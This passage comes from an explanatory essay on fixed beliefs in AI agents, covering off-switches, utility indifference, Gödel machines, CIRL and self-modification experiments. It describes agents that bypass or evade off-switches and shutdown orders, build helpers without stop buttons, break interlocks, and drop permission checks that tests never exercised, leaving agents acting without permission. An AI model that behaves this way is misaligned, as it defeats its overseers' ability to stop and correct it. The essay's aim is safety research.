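If p is 1, the second term disappears no matter how large g is. The table uses a saving of 0.001 cans a day and adds another routine, which parks the robot's arm safely when somebody presses the switch. Without that routine, the arm would fall and do damage that the robot counts as a loss of 500 cans.

| Routine the robot could delete | g | Value of deleting it if p = 1 | Value of deleting it if p = 0.999 |
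|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the belief about the switch fixed | +30 | 0.001 | 0.031 |
| Parks the arm after a press | −500 | 0.001 | −0.499 |

The robot that is certain of its belief deletes both routines to save two cans every 1,000 days. A robot whose designers fixed its belief at 0.999 would keep the parking routine, but it would have 31 times as much reason to delete the routine that fixes its belief. A little doubt therefore helps preserve a belief only if the agent's own goals would suffer without that belief. Designers usually want to build in beliefs about off-switches and reward channels because the agent could gain by learning the truth, and in those cases doubt gives the agent an extra reason to remove the belief.

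Designers could require a strict gain before the agent changes itself. Bill Hibbard used this rule in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) to prove that his agent would not change its utility function, reasoning that a change that brings no improvement is not worth the effort. The rule would protect the robot's belief only if deleting the routine saved nothing, because even a saving of 0.001 cans is a strict gain.

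Noise gives the certain robot some reason to keep its belief. If technicians sometimes reach past the switch for a light, a robot that could learn about presses might misread the movement and waste an hour locking the switch away. The certain robot would see this as a mistake that loses 10 cans. If it expects one such mistake every 1,000 days, it expects to lose 0.01 cans a day by deleting the routine and gain only 0.001, so it keeps the routine. Designers might add noise to every sensor model so that no observation has probability zero, and this could therefore also help preserve the belief. But the robot could avoid the loss by building a successor that ignored ambiguous movements and revised the belief only after an observation that the certain robot considers impossible.

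Compensating rewards have a similar weakness. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* describes an agent that first maximises a reward R and later switches to another reward, R′. At the switch, it receives a correction

C = V\*(R) − V(R′),

where V\*(R) is the most it could still have expected from R, and V(R′) is what it now expects from R′. If these are 100 and 60, the correction is 40 and the agent's total is 100. If the agent will do badly at R′ and earn only 20, the correction is 80 and the total is still 100. Armstrong and O'Rourke remark that an agent could delete C without gaining or losing any expected reward.

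They suggest subtracting slightly less, (1 − ε)V(R′), which makes the total V\*(R) + εV(R′). With an ε of 0.01, the agent expects 100.6 if it will earn 60 from R′ and 100.2 if it will earn 20. They expect this to make the correction more stable, and think the agent would probably still switch as intended. But it also gives the agent a slight reason to prepare for R′ too early. The agent would give up 0.3 of R to raise its later earnings from R′ by 40, because 1% of 40 is 0.4.

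### Successors and helpers

An agent may leave itself unchanged and still build another agent that lacks its built-in belief. Holtman discusses this in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. His agent with safety interlocks plans in a world where its stop button has no effect, and any helper it builds is meant to earn more reward in that world. Suppose fitting the can-collecting robot's helper with a stop button would take six minutes, enough time to collect one can. In the robot's planning world, a stop button never prevents any agent from collecting cans, so the robot leaves the button out. When a technician presses the robot's own button, the robot stops but the helper keeps collecting cans.

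The interlock that limits the agent's expected reward gives some protection, because it measures what the agent and its helper could achieve together and so may stop the agent before it finishes building the helper. But if the total passes the limit only after the helper has started, the interlock stops only the agent. Holtman described the general problem of stopping such helpers as unsolved. An LCDT agent has no motive to stop using LCDT, but a machine it builds might not use it.

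Holtman's agent may also destroy its interlocks by accident. If its reward is a number that a sensor sends to its computer, it can raise the number by writing directly to the part of the computer that receives it. The planning world doesn't give the agent much reason to preserve the other parts, including those that run the interlocks, so it may break them while trying to gain access to the part that receives the number.

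Holtman would limit how much reward the agent can get for any reading, which caps its total possible gain at some amount B. His alarms around the sensor would also guard the computer, and the agent would lose more than B each time they went off. With a penalty of 200B, even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms isn't worthwhile, because its expected penalty is 2B. These measures depend on the agent predicting the alarms correctly.

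### Changes that need a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that changes itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, u. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and another program that searches for proofs. When the search produces a proof that

u(make this change now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching),

the machine makes the change, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side takes account of every change the machine might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that making the change is better than waiting for an alternative, provided that the machine's axioms are consistent.

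The axioms are the statements that the machine may use without proof. They cover six subjects: how the hardware works, what brings positive or negative rewards, how the environment behaves, the standard rules of mathematics and probability, the software's initial state, and the utility function. A designer could put a built-in belief among the axioms about the environment. But the machine can change its axioms too if it proves that the change is useful, for instance by replacing them with theorems that follow from them. It can change its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

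A false axiom allows harmful changes even if every step of the proof is valid. If the machine has an axiom that nobody will ever press the off-switch, it can prove that deleting the routine for parking the arm saves memory and does no harm. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version in which > becomes ≥, so the machine needs to prove only that a change will do no harm. That version could delete the routine even if this saved no memory. It might also replace the axiom with a weaker one, if it could prove that the weaker axiom leads to equally good decisions whenever nobody presses the switch.

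Worse problems arise if the machine observes something that its axioms rule out. The machine can read part of its own memory and add what it finds as a theorem. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, only external inputs can change two bits of memory that carry the reward. If this is an axiom and a hardware fault changes the bits, the machine may end up with contradictory theorems. Because anything follows from a contradiction, it could then prove that it should erase itself.

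Schmidhuber suggests that a probabilistic version would be more realistic, since real hardware makes errors. If the machine gives a prediction a probability below one, the prediction can fail without causing a contradiction. But a designer who adopts this version to avoid contradictions can no longer make the belief completely certain.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) discuss two further limits in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness, so an agent cannot fully certify a successor that relies on the same system. They also prove that a program able to rewrite all its own code can rewrite any safety rule in that code, and conclude that safety rules must be kept where the program cannot change them.

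Their result about code describes what a program can change, not what it would choose to change. The realistic chess agent can rewrite its utility function too, but expects to lose by doing so. They also found no evidence that current language models have full access to their own weights. But the ability to change the code is more worrying in an agent that is certain of its built-in belief, because it may expect to lose nothing by changing the rule.

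### Beliefs that lose their meaning

An agent can also lose a built-in belief by adopting a better world model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms, and it has to work out what its goal means before it can plan. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model refers to.

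The same can happen to a belief. Suppose the can-collecting robot is certain that its arm cannot affect "the camera", and later adopts a model with a lens, a light sensor, a cable and a program that counts cans. It has received no evidence against the old belief, but it must now decide whether the belief covers the cable.

de Blanc proposes a mathematical translation from the new model to the old one. For each state in the new model, a function φ gives the probabilities of the corresponding states in the old model. A program searches for the φ, and for a reverse translation, that make the two models agree as closely as possible about the results of actions and about what the agent will observe. It measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

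He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best of ten searches gave the following translation.

| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
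| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent keeps its goal, because the old right-hand end corresponds to the new one, but it may lose a certainty about a place in the middle. Suppose the designers had made the agent certain that the old place 3 contained no trap, while it gave the old place 2 a 10% chance of containing one. The agent is still certain that the new place 4 contains no trap. But the new place 3 corresponds to the old place 2 about half the time, so the agent gives it about a 5% chance of containing a trap. The agent can revise that figure when it sees new evidence, even though the figure rests partly on the belief about the old place 3, which the designers meant to put beyond doubt.

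de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. He mentions that defining a goal in terms of the agent's inputs would avoid the crisis, because the possible inputs stay the same whatever model the agent uses. AIXI's goal is of this kind. A designer could also state a belief in terms of inputs, for example that a certain signal will never arrive. But that belief would be about the signal and not about the switch that sends it, and somebody might install a different switch.

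### Experiments with agents that change themselves

Recent experiments have tested whether language-model agents keep their safety properties when they change themselves. These properties are mostly refusals, permission checks and limits on sharing information, so the experiments are indirect evidence about built-in beliefs.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and saved the strategies it learned. On a separate test of requests for harmful code, it originally refused 99.4% of the time, but only 54.4% when given its saved strategies. The rate at which harmful requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's weights had not changed, the strategies concerned programming, and nobody had asked it to become less careful.

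Retraining had similar effects. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of models that had trained themselves on self-generated tasks, and every model had become less safe. When the researchers repeated one of these training methods and tested two models every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. An agent that operated a computer avoided phishing sites before it trained itself but clicked on them afterwards.

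*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) tested personal assistants that could edit their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. The assistants worked with a fictional user's emails, calendar and financial records. They first did a series of ordinary tasks, during which they could change themselves, and then new tasks that tested their safety. Identical assistants that had not changed themselves took the same tests. The modified assistants completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unmodified ones, but failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the unmodified assistants failed none.

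Das and colleagues rewrote the tasks repeatedly to find cases in which only the modified assistant failed, so these failure rates don't estimate how often such assistants would fail in ordinary use. A comparison across all the versions they tried is more informative, though they wrote those versions to provoke failures too. The modified assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or about 32%, and the unmodified ones in 833, or about 24%.

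Some assistants kept the safety notice at the top of their instructions but stopped following it, because they had added a rule about what to do "always" or by default and that rule took priority. One assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked to, instead of by default. A program that monitored the written reasoning of the model Kimi K2.5 caught 90.0% of harmful outputs from assistants that had edited their instructions, but only 54.8% from assistants that had edited their tools. An assistant may not notice that a tool is unsafe, so its reasoning about using the tool can be harmless.

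An experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, comes closest to the example of the deleted routine. They started with correct programs that checked permission before every protected action, and had language models rewrite them over several generations to run more efficiently. One change was to store the result of a check and repeat the check only when the user's access token changed. The rewritten programs passed all the tests, because none of the tests could withdraw permission without changing the token.

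After four generations, the researchers introduced a new way to withdraw permission that left the token unchanged. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten, 22 then acted without permission. The original programs, which still checked every time, all remained correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs mostly erred by failing to do permitted work, and Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. The tests had never included the new situation, so skipping a check saved money with no apparent downside. That was enough for models to drop the check, even without being certain that the situation was impossible.

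The fault sometimes continued after it was detected. In another part of the experiment, a controller chose which program to run from an archive of earlier versions. When it ranked them by their old test scores, it kept running unsafe programs in 22 of 48 cases, even though each of those archives contained a correct program. When it retested them under the new conditions, in all 48 cases it chose a program that passed, although six of these programs still acted without permission in a separate set of tests.

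Under a different rule, the current program kept running even if it and all its proposed replacements failed. Zhang and colleagues gave the same failing programs and replacements to a controller that returned to the original program instead, which restored safety every time. Starting repairs from the original also helped. Of 42 unsafe programs, 14 were still unsafe after six generations of edits to the current version, compared with one after edits to the original. When the researchers ran the full set of tests from the start, the final programs were all correct and still cost over 43% less to run.

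These results are a reason to keep an untouched copy of the original agent and test it again whenever conditions change. They apply most directly to code with a clear specification. The models that did the editing stayed the same, and Zhang and colleagues supplied the permission rules and the tests from outside. A language model that retrained itself might also change how it judged its successors.

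Some designers prevent the agent from changing its safety rules. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes robots whose improvement procedure cannot alter the rules for accepting a new version. Each rule includes a safety condition that the researchers fixed before the runs it would be used to evaluate. Such conditions have to test safety separately from performance because better performance does not show that an agent is still safe, as *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out.

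A designer could protect a built-in belief in the same way, by storing it in a file the agent can't write to and rejecting any new version of the agent that doesn't use the file. The tests would have to include situations the agent considers impossible, because it has no reason to prepare its successors for them. They would also have to cover any tools and helpers the agent builds, since these may never read the file.

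## When designers should fix a belief and when they should leave it open to evidence

Keeping a belief in place through retraining and self-modification takes so much work that designers need a good reason to fix it. Suppose they make the can-collecting robot certain that a fall down the stairs would destroy it. The belief is true, so the robot loses nothing by holding it. The robot could test the belief directly only by falling, and it would then be too broken to use what it had learned.

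The fixed belief would also protect the robot from deception. Suppose a visitor shows the robot doctored videos of similar robots falling down stairs unharmed. An open-minded robot that treats each video as independent evidence will eventually conclude that falls are harmless. A robot that is certain that falls are harmful won't change its mind, no matter how many videos it sees or how clever the arguments it hears. GPT-5, by contrast, changed nearly three quarters of its answers when another model tried to persuade it.

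An open-minded robot could also resist the visitor if it realised that all the videos came from one person with a motive to lie. It would then expect to see them whether or not falls were harmless, so they would hardly change its odds. Manipulation is therefore a reason to fix a belief only if designers doubt that the agent can judge its sources. They have reason to doubt this of language models, since Llama often accepted a false account that a search tool returned.

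In *Wittgenstein and ML*, Nardo guesses that hinge beliefs make a model safer but less capable, and is unsure whether the trade is worthwhile. The loss of capability seems likely, because a model with fewer hinges can describe more possible worlds, and Nardo notes that machine learning had been moving towards free beliefs for ten years. Nardo also suggests that researchers might find a regularity in a trained network's parameters and rebuild the network with that regularity in its architecture. Designers could then fix a belief after the evidence had supported it.

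### What it costs to ignore free evidence

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. *Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow) explains that evidence is free in this sense only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunities.

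Suppose the robot's camera is crooked one day in ten because its arm knocked it the night before. Cans collected while the camera is crooked don't count. If the robot starts collecting at once, 80 cans count when the camera is straight and none when it is crooked. If it spends an hour straightening the camera first, 70 count either way. The table shows each result multiplied by its probability.

| | Camera straight (0.9) | Camera crooked (0.1) | Expected cans |
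|---|---|---|---|
| Collects at once | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Straightens the camera first | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Looks, then takes the better action | 72 | 7 | 79 |

If the robot doesn't look, its best choice is to collect at once. It gives up 7 cans a day by refusing a free look. The evidence doesn't have to be reliable, as long as the robot knows how reliable it is. A glance that was right nine times in ten would still be worth 5.4 cans.

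Good's proof generalises the table. Let f(a, k) be the number in the row for action a and the column for observation k. Then

Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k).

On the left, the agent looks first and takes the largest number in each column, while on the right it has to choose one row for all the columns. The two sides are equal only if one row is at least as good as every other in every column. Ahmed and Salow compare the agent that looks first to a government that may choose a separate tax system for each state, which can always do at least as well as it would with one system for the whole country.

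A robot that is certain its arm cannot affect the camera, and therefore that the camera is straight, expects 80 cans whether or not it looks. This doesn't violate Good's theorem, but the robot expects to gain nothing by looking, so it won't spend even a second doing so. It will average 72 cans and have to attribute the shortfall to something other than the camera.

Good's theorem measures the value of evidence by how much it helps the agent achieve its own goals, so it is only a limited argument against built-in beliefs. The agent with the magic box would gain enormously from learning that a sheet of paper can fool its camera, but this would harm everyone else. The theorem therefore gives designers a reason to leave a belief open only if they want the agent to succeed at what it would do with the truth.

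The proof also has exceptions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that it assumes that looking changes nothing that matters. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he uses it up by lighting it to check. A robot that tests a belief about falls by falling down the stairs could likewise damage itself. The proof also assumes that the agent expects to reason properly afterwards. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes that a worm in his brain will soon make him conclude the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He would do better to decide before seeing the result, and so would a robot that expects somebody to tamper with its reasoning in this way.

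In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz adds the case of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who the villain is. In another of his examples, a predictor has already filled some boxes based on whether it expected the agent to look out of the window. The agent cannot change their contents, but if it looks, it learns that the boxes probably hold less. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also notes that information can reduce expected utility when actions change the probabilities of states.

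Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception, in which the agent cannot tell exactly what it has learned. A clock has no markings and one hand, which points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. An observer can judge the direction only to within one place. If the hand points to 53, the observer learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Suppose a bet on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and pays $1. Before looking, the observer would decline both bets. After looking, the observer would bet on "even", because two of the three possibilities are even, and would lose because 53 is odd. The observer would buy the losing bet in the same way wherever the hand pointed. This result depends on a disputed account of blurred perception, but if the account is right, an agent with a blurry sensor may do better not to use the sensor.

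### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off-switch alone

Designers have wanted to fix beliefs about off-switches so that agents would leave the switches alone. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found, by an argument much like Good's, that doubt can also lead an agent to leave its off-switch alone.

In their game, a robot that wants whatever is best for a person is considering an action worth U to that person. The person knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot can bypass its off switch and act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch it off.

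Suppose U is either 10 or −10. The table shows what the robot expects from acting and from waiting.

| Robot's probability that U is 10 | Acts at once | Waits for a person who is always right | Waits for a person who is wrong one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

The two doubtful robots wait, because the person will stop them if the action is bad. The certain robot bypasses the switch, because it sees no benefit in waiting and expects a loss if the person ever makes mistakes. With these stakes, a robot waits as long as its confidence in its plan is below the person's reliability, which here is 95%.

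With a person who is always right, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}.

In the first row, this is the smaller of 6 and 4. The gain disappears if the robot assigns zero probability to U being positive or zero probability to U being negative.

A built-in belief about what people want would keep the robot in the bottom row whatever they did. This is fine if the belief is right and the person is unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off-switch. But if the belief is wrong and U is −10, the robot will treat the person's attempt to stop it as a mistake. A built-in belief that presses are random does similar damage, because a random press carries no information about U.

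Making the robot as doubtful as possible doesn't solve this problem. In one version of the game, where the robot received a noisy estimate of U, it produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra doubt gave it more reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend accurate uncertainty. They also warn that a robot with other ways of learning about U might disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself.

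*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any distribution of beliefs and any pattern of human error and shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

### When the truth is not among the possibilities

A doubtful robot accepts correction because it thinks the person may know better. It may stop doing so if its prior excludes what the person really wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at each step, infers the person's preferences from the orders so far and then does what it thinks best. Each action has a list of features, and the person's preferences are the weights on those features:

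reward = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …,

where φᵢ is the amount of feature i and θᵢ is its weight. If the robot's model is correct, it can do at least as well as one that always obeys, because it can overrule the person's mistakes.

Leaving out a feature amounts to being certain that its weight is zero. Suppose a manager orders the can-collecting robot to take the long way round because people are in a meeting, but the robot's model has no feature for noise. If the long way has no advantage in its model, the order makes no sense under any weights the robot considers plausible, so the robot treats it as a mistake and drives noisily past the meeting. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind follows an order only if some possible set of weights would make it the best choice.

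In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots that were missing some of the features obeyed less than they should have, and people could have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first but eventually did as well as possible. Designers who don't know what people care about are therefore safer letting the robot consider too many features than too few.

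Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action if that order were its only evidence about the person's preferences. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

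Carey (2017) is less optimistic in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind these games. In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 to the person and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of games, a programmer has made a sign error in the robot's reward function, so that −50 looks like 54. The robot assigns this error zero probability.

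The faulty robot values the risky plan at either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it carries out the plan whatever the person orders. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and the plan is worth −50, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5 per game. The person can gain at most 2 from any game, so they expect a loss from playing, whatever orders they give. An off-switch doesn't help if the robot may decide whether to obey it, because the robot calculates that shutting down would be worse than carrying out the plan.

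Carey then hard-codes the response to a shutdown order. The person orders the safe plan and shuts the robot down if it starts the risky one anyway. The expected result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. But if the robot can take a detour to where the shutdown order won't reach it, the faulty robot does so, and the person expects a loss again. A large reward for shutting down would make working robots shut down too. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned solves the problem only if the detour reduces the robot's reward.

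Carey modelled a sign error, but he notes that an erroneous prior would cause the same problem. He also found a gap in the test for missing features. Suppose the robot's model treats shutting down and some other action as the same action. When the person orders a shutdown, the robot records an order for the merged action, which it predicted perfectly. It therefore passes the test, but it performs the other action forever instead of shutting down.

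Carey wants a small, verified module that can shut the robot down even if the robot's prior and reward function are wrong, and a slight incentive for the robot to keep the module. Designers would then fix a response, much as a shield fixes which actions an agent may take, and could leave the robot's beliefs about people open to evidence.

More evidence will not always settle a belief that designers leave open. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a robot that watches what a person does and infers the goal. Suppose one goal has a single best action, and a second goal has two equally good actions, one of which is the same as the first goal's. If the robot starts out treating the goals as equally likely and the person takes the shared action, the robot's probability for the first goal rises only to 2/3, even if the person never makes a mistake. The robot should remain unsure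 in this case, because if designers forced it to pick a goal, it would have no reason to ask the person which one is right.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

An agent can be careful without believing anything false. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that updates its beliefs in the ordinary way but judges each plan by the worst result it considers plausible. The agent lists its world models from most to least probable and stops once their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan whose lowest value across the listed models is highest.

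Suppose the can-collecting robot is considering a new shortcut. Its usual route is worth 0.6 in every model.

| Model of the shortcut | Probability | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.9 |
| Cluttered | 8% | 0.5 |
| Leads to a fall | 2% | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian robot values the shortcut at 0.85 and takes it. With β at 0.95, the robot considers the first two models, values the shortcut at 0.5 and keeps to its usual route. With β at 0.99, it also considers the fall. The robot's probabilities are the same in all three cases, and people can inspect them to learn how dangerous the shortcut probably is.

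Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor. At each step, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior. If the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's cautious plan by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also defers to the mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

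Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the robot knocking over a filing cabinet. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a twin that behaves identically until E happens and pays nothing afterwards. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the twin's prior probability. If that is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the risk is at most 1% over the agent's whole lifetime. This twin closely resembles the ones behind the dogmatic prior. There, the twins needed most of the agent's belief, but here a small share is enough, because the agent plans for the worst model on its list.

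The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. The twin only has to be among the agent's models, and it will be if a program can recognise E without too much computation. People can also relax the limit. For example, if the mentor knocks over a cabinet and the rewards continue, the agent has evidence against that twin.

The agent avoids good novelties along with bad ones. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and the full version of the agent would require too much computing to run. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, and in his interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen called his attempts to make a practical version "tricky".

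### Keeping predictions apart from decisions

Designers could also put accurate beliefs in one system and leave the decisions to another. Yoshua Bengio and others proposed such a design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argued for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The design centres on a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Developers train the predictor to match the Bayesian posterior for a fixed set of data. They never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its answers.

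Developers also label the data to stop the predictor from imitating people. If a website claims that a bridge is safe, the predictor learns only that the website made the claim and must infer separately whether the bridge is safe. Measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count as facts.

Ordinary code that people can inspect then selects the action. Before acting or releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the action or answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with doing nothing. If the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, the odds rise about tenfold and the log-odds rise by 2.3. If the limit is 2, the code withholds the answer.

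A false built-in belief would defeat this check. A predictor that was certain the robot's arm could not affect the camera would predict no such effect from any plan to move the arm. The design needs a calibrated predictor, above all one that is not confident without good evidence.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

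R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors that score similarly on the training objective, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is small because a predictor could cause serious harm only by consistently underestimating the danger across many questions, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for doing so. They have not measured R or C, and so far the labelling system exists only as a list of requirements.

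The bound measures danger by what the data make probable, which may differ from the truth. It also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the predictor as one component of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls.

### Honesty towards the AI

Designers who give a model a false belief are deceiving it, and developers have started to discuss publicly whether they should. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) describes the character the company wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic commits to being honest with Claude, but balances this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be too dangerous to set up for real.

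Deception is easiest to justify in tests like the one by Højmark and colleagues, who gave copies of models invented information about the grader to measure how far the models pursued reward. Only the research copies were given false beliefs, and developers learned something about the original models that they could not easily have learned by asking them.

A false belief is harder to justify in a model that people use. A model that believes a falsehood will repeat it to its users, as Llama did about the Kansas vote, so its developers deceive the users too. The constitution also permits Claude to refuse work it considers wrong, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Developers could get round a refusal by making the model believe something false about the work, and the permission would then mean little.

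*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* is about whether Claude should defer to people, but one of its criticisms is relevant here. In the constitution, Anthropic asks models to defer while people cannot yet verify their values, and promises in return to "try to fulfill our obligations to Claude". The essay compares this to begging. It argues that Anthropic has no reliable way to make a model accept correction, and hopes that the model will cooperate if Anthropic cooperates with it. If so, a model that discovers a lie has less reason to cooperate.

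The off-switch game suggests how much trust could matter. A robot that was 90% sure of its plan waited for a person who was right 95% of the time. Suppose the robot learns that one in five of the person's decisions is part of a staged exercise and no better than a coin toss. The person is now right only 86% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5), so the robot does better to ignore the switch. Claude already has reason to be suspicious, since outsiders can easily pose as Anthropic in messages to it.

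Whether a false belief also wrongs the model depends on whether the model has interests, which remains an open question. Developers can avoid some of the problem by telling a model that they sometimes stage scenarios, without saying which ones. They can also choose methods that don't require a lie, such as effective disbelief. An agent designed this way can know exactly how its designers altered its rewards and will still behave as they intended.
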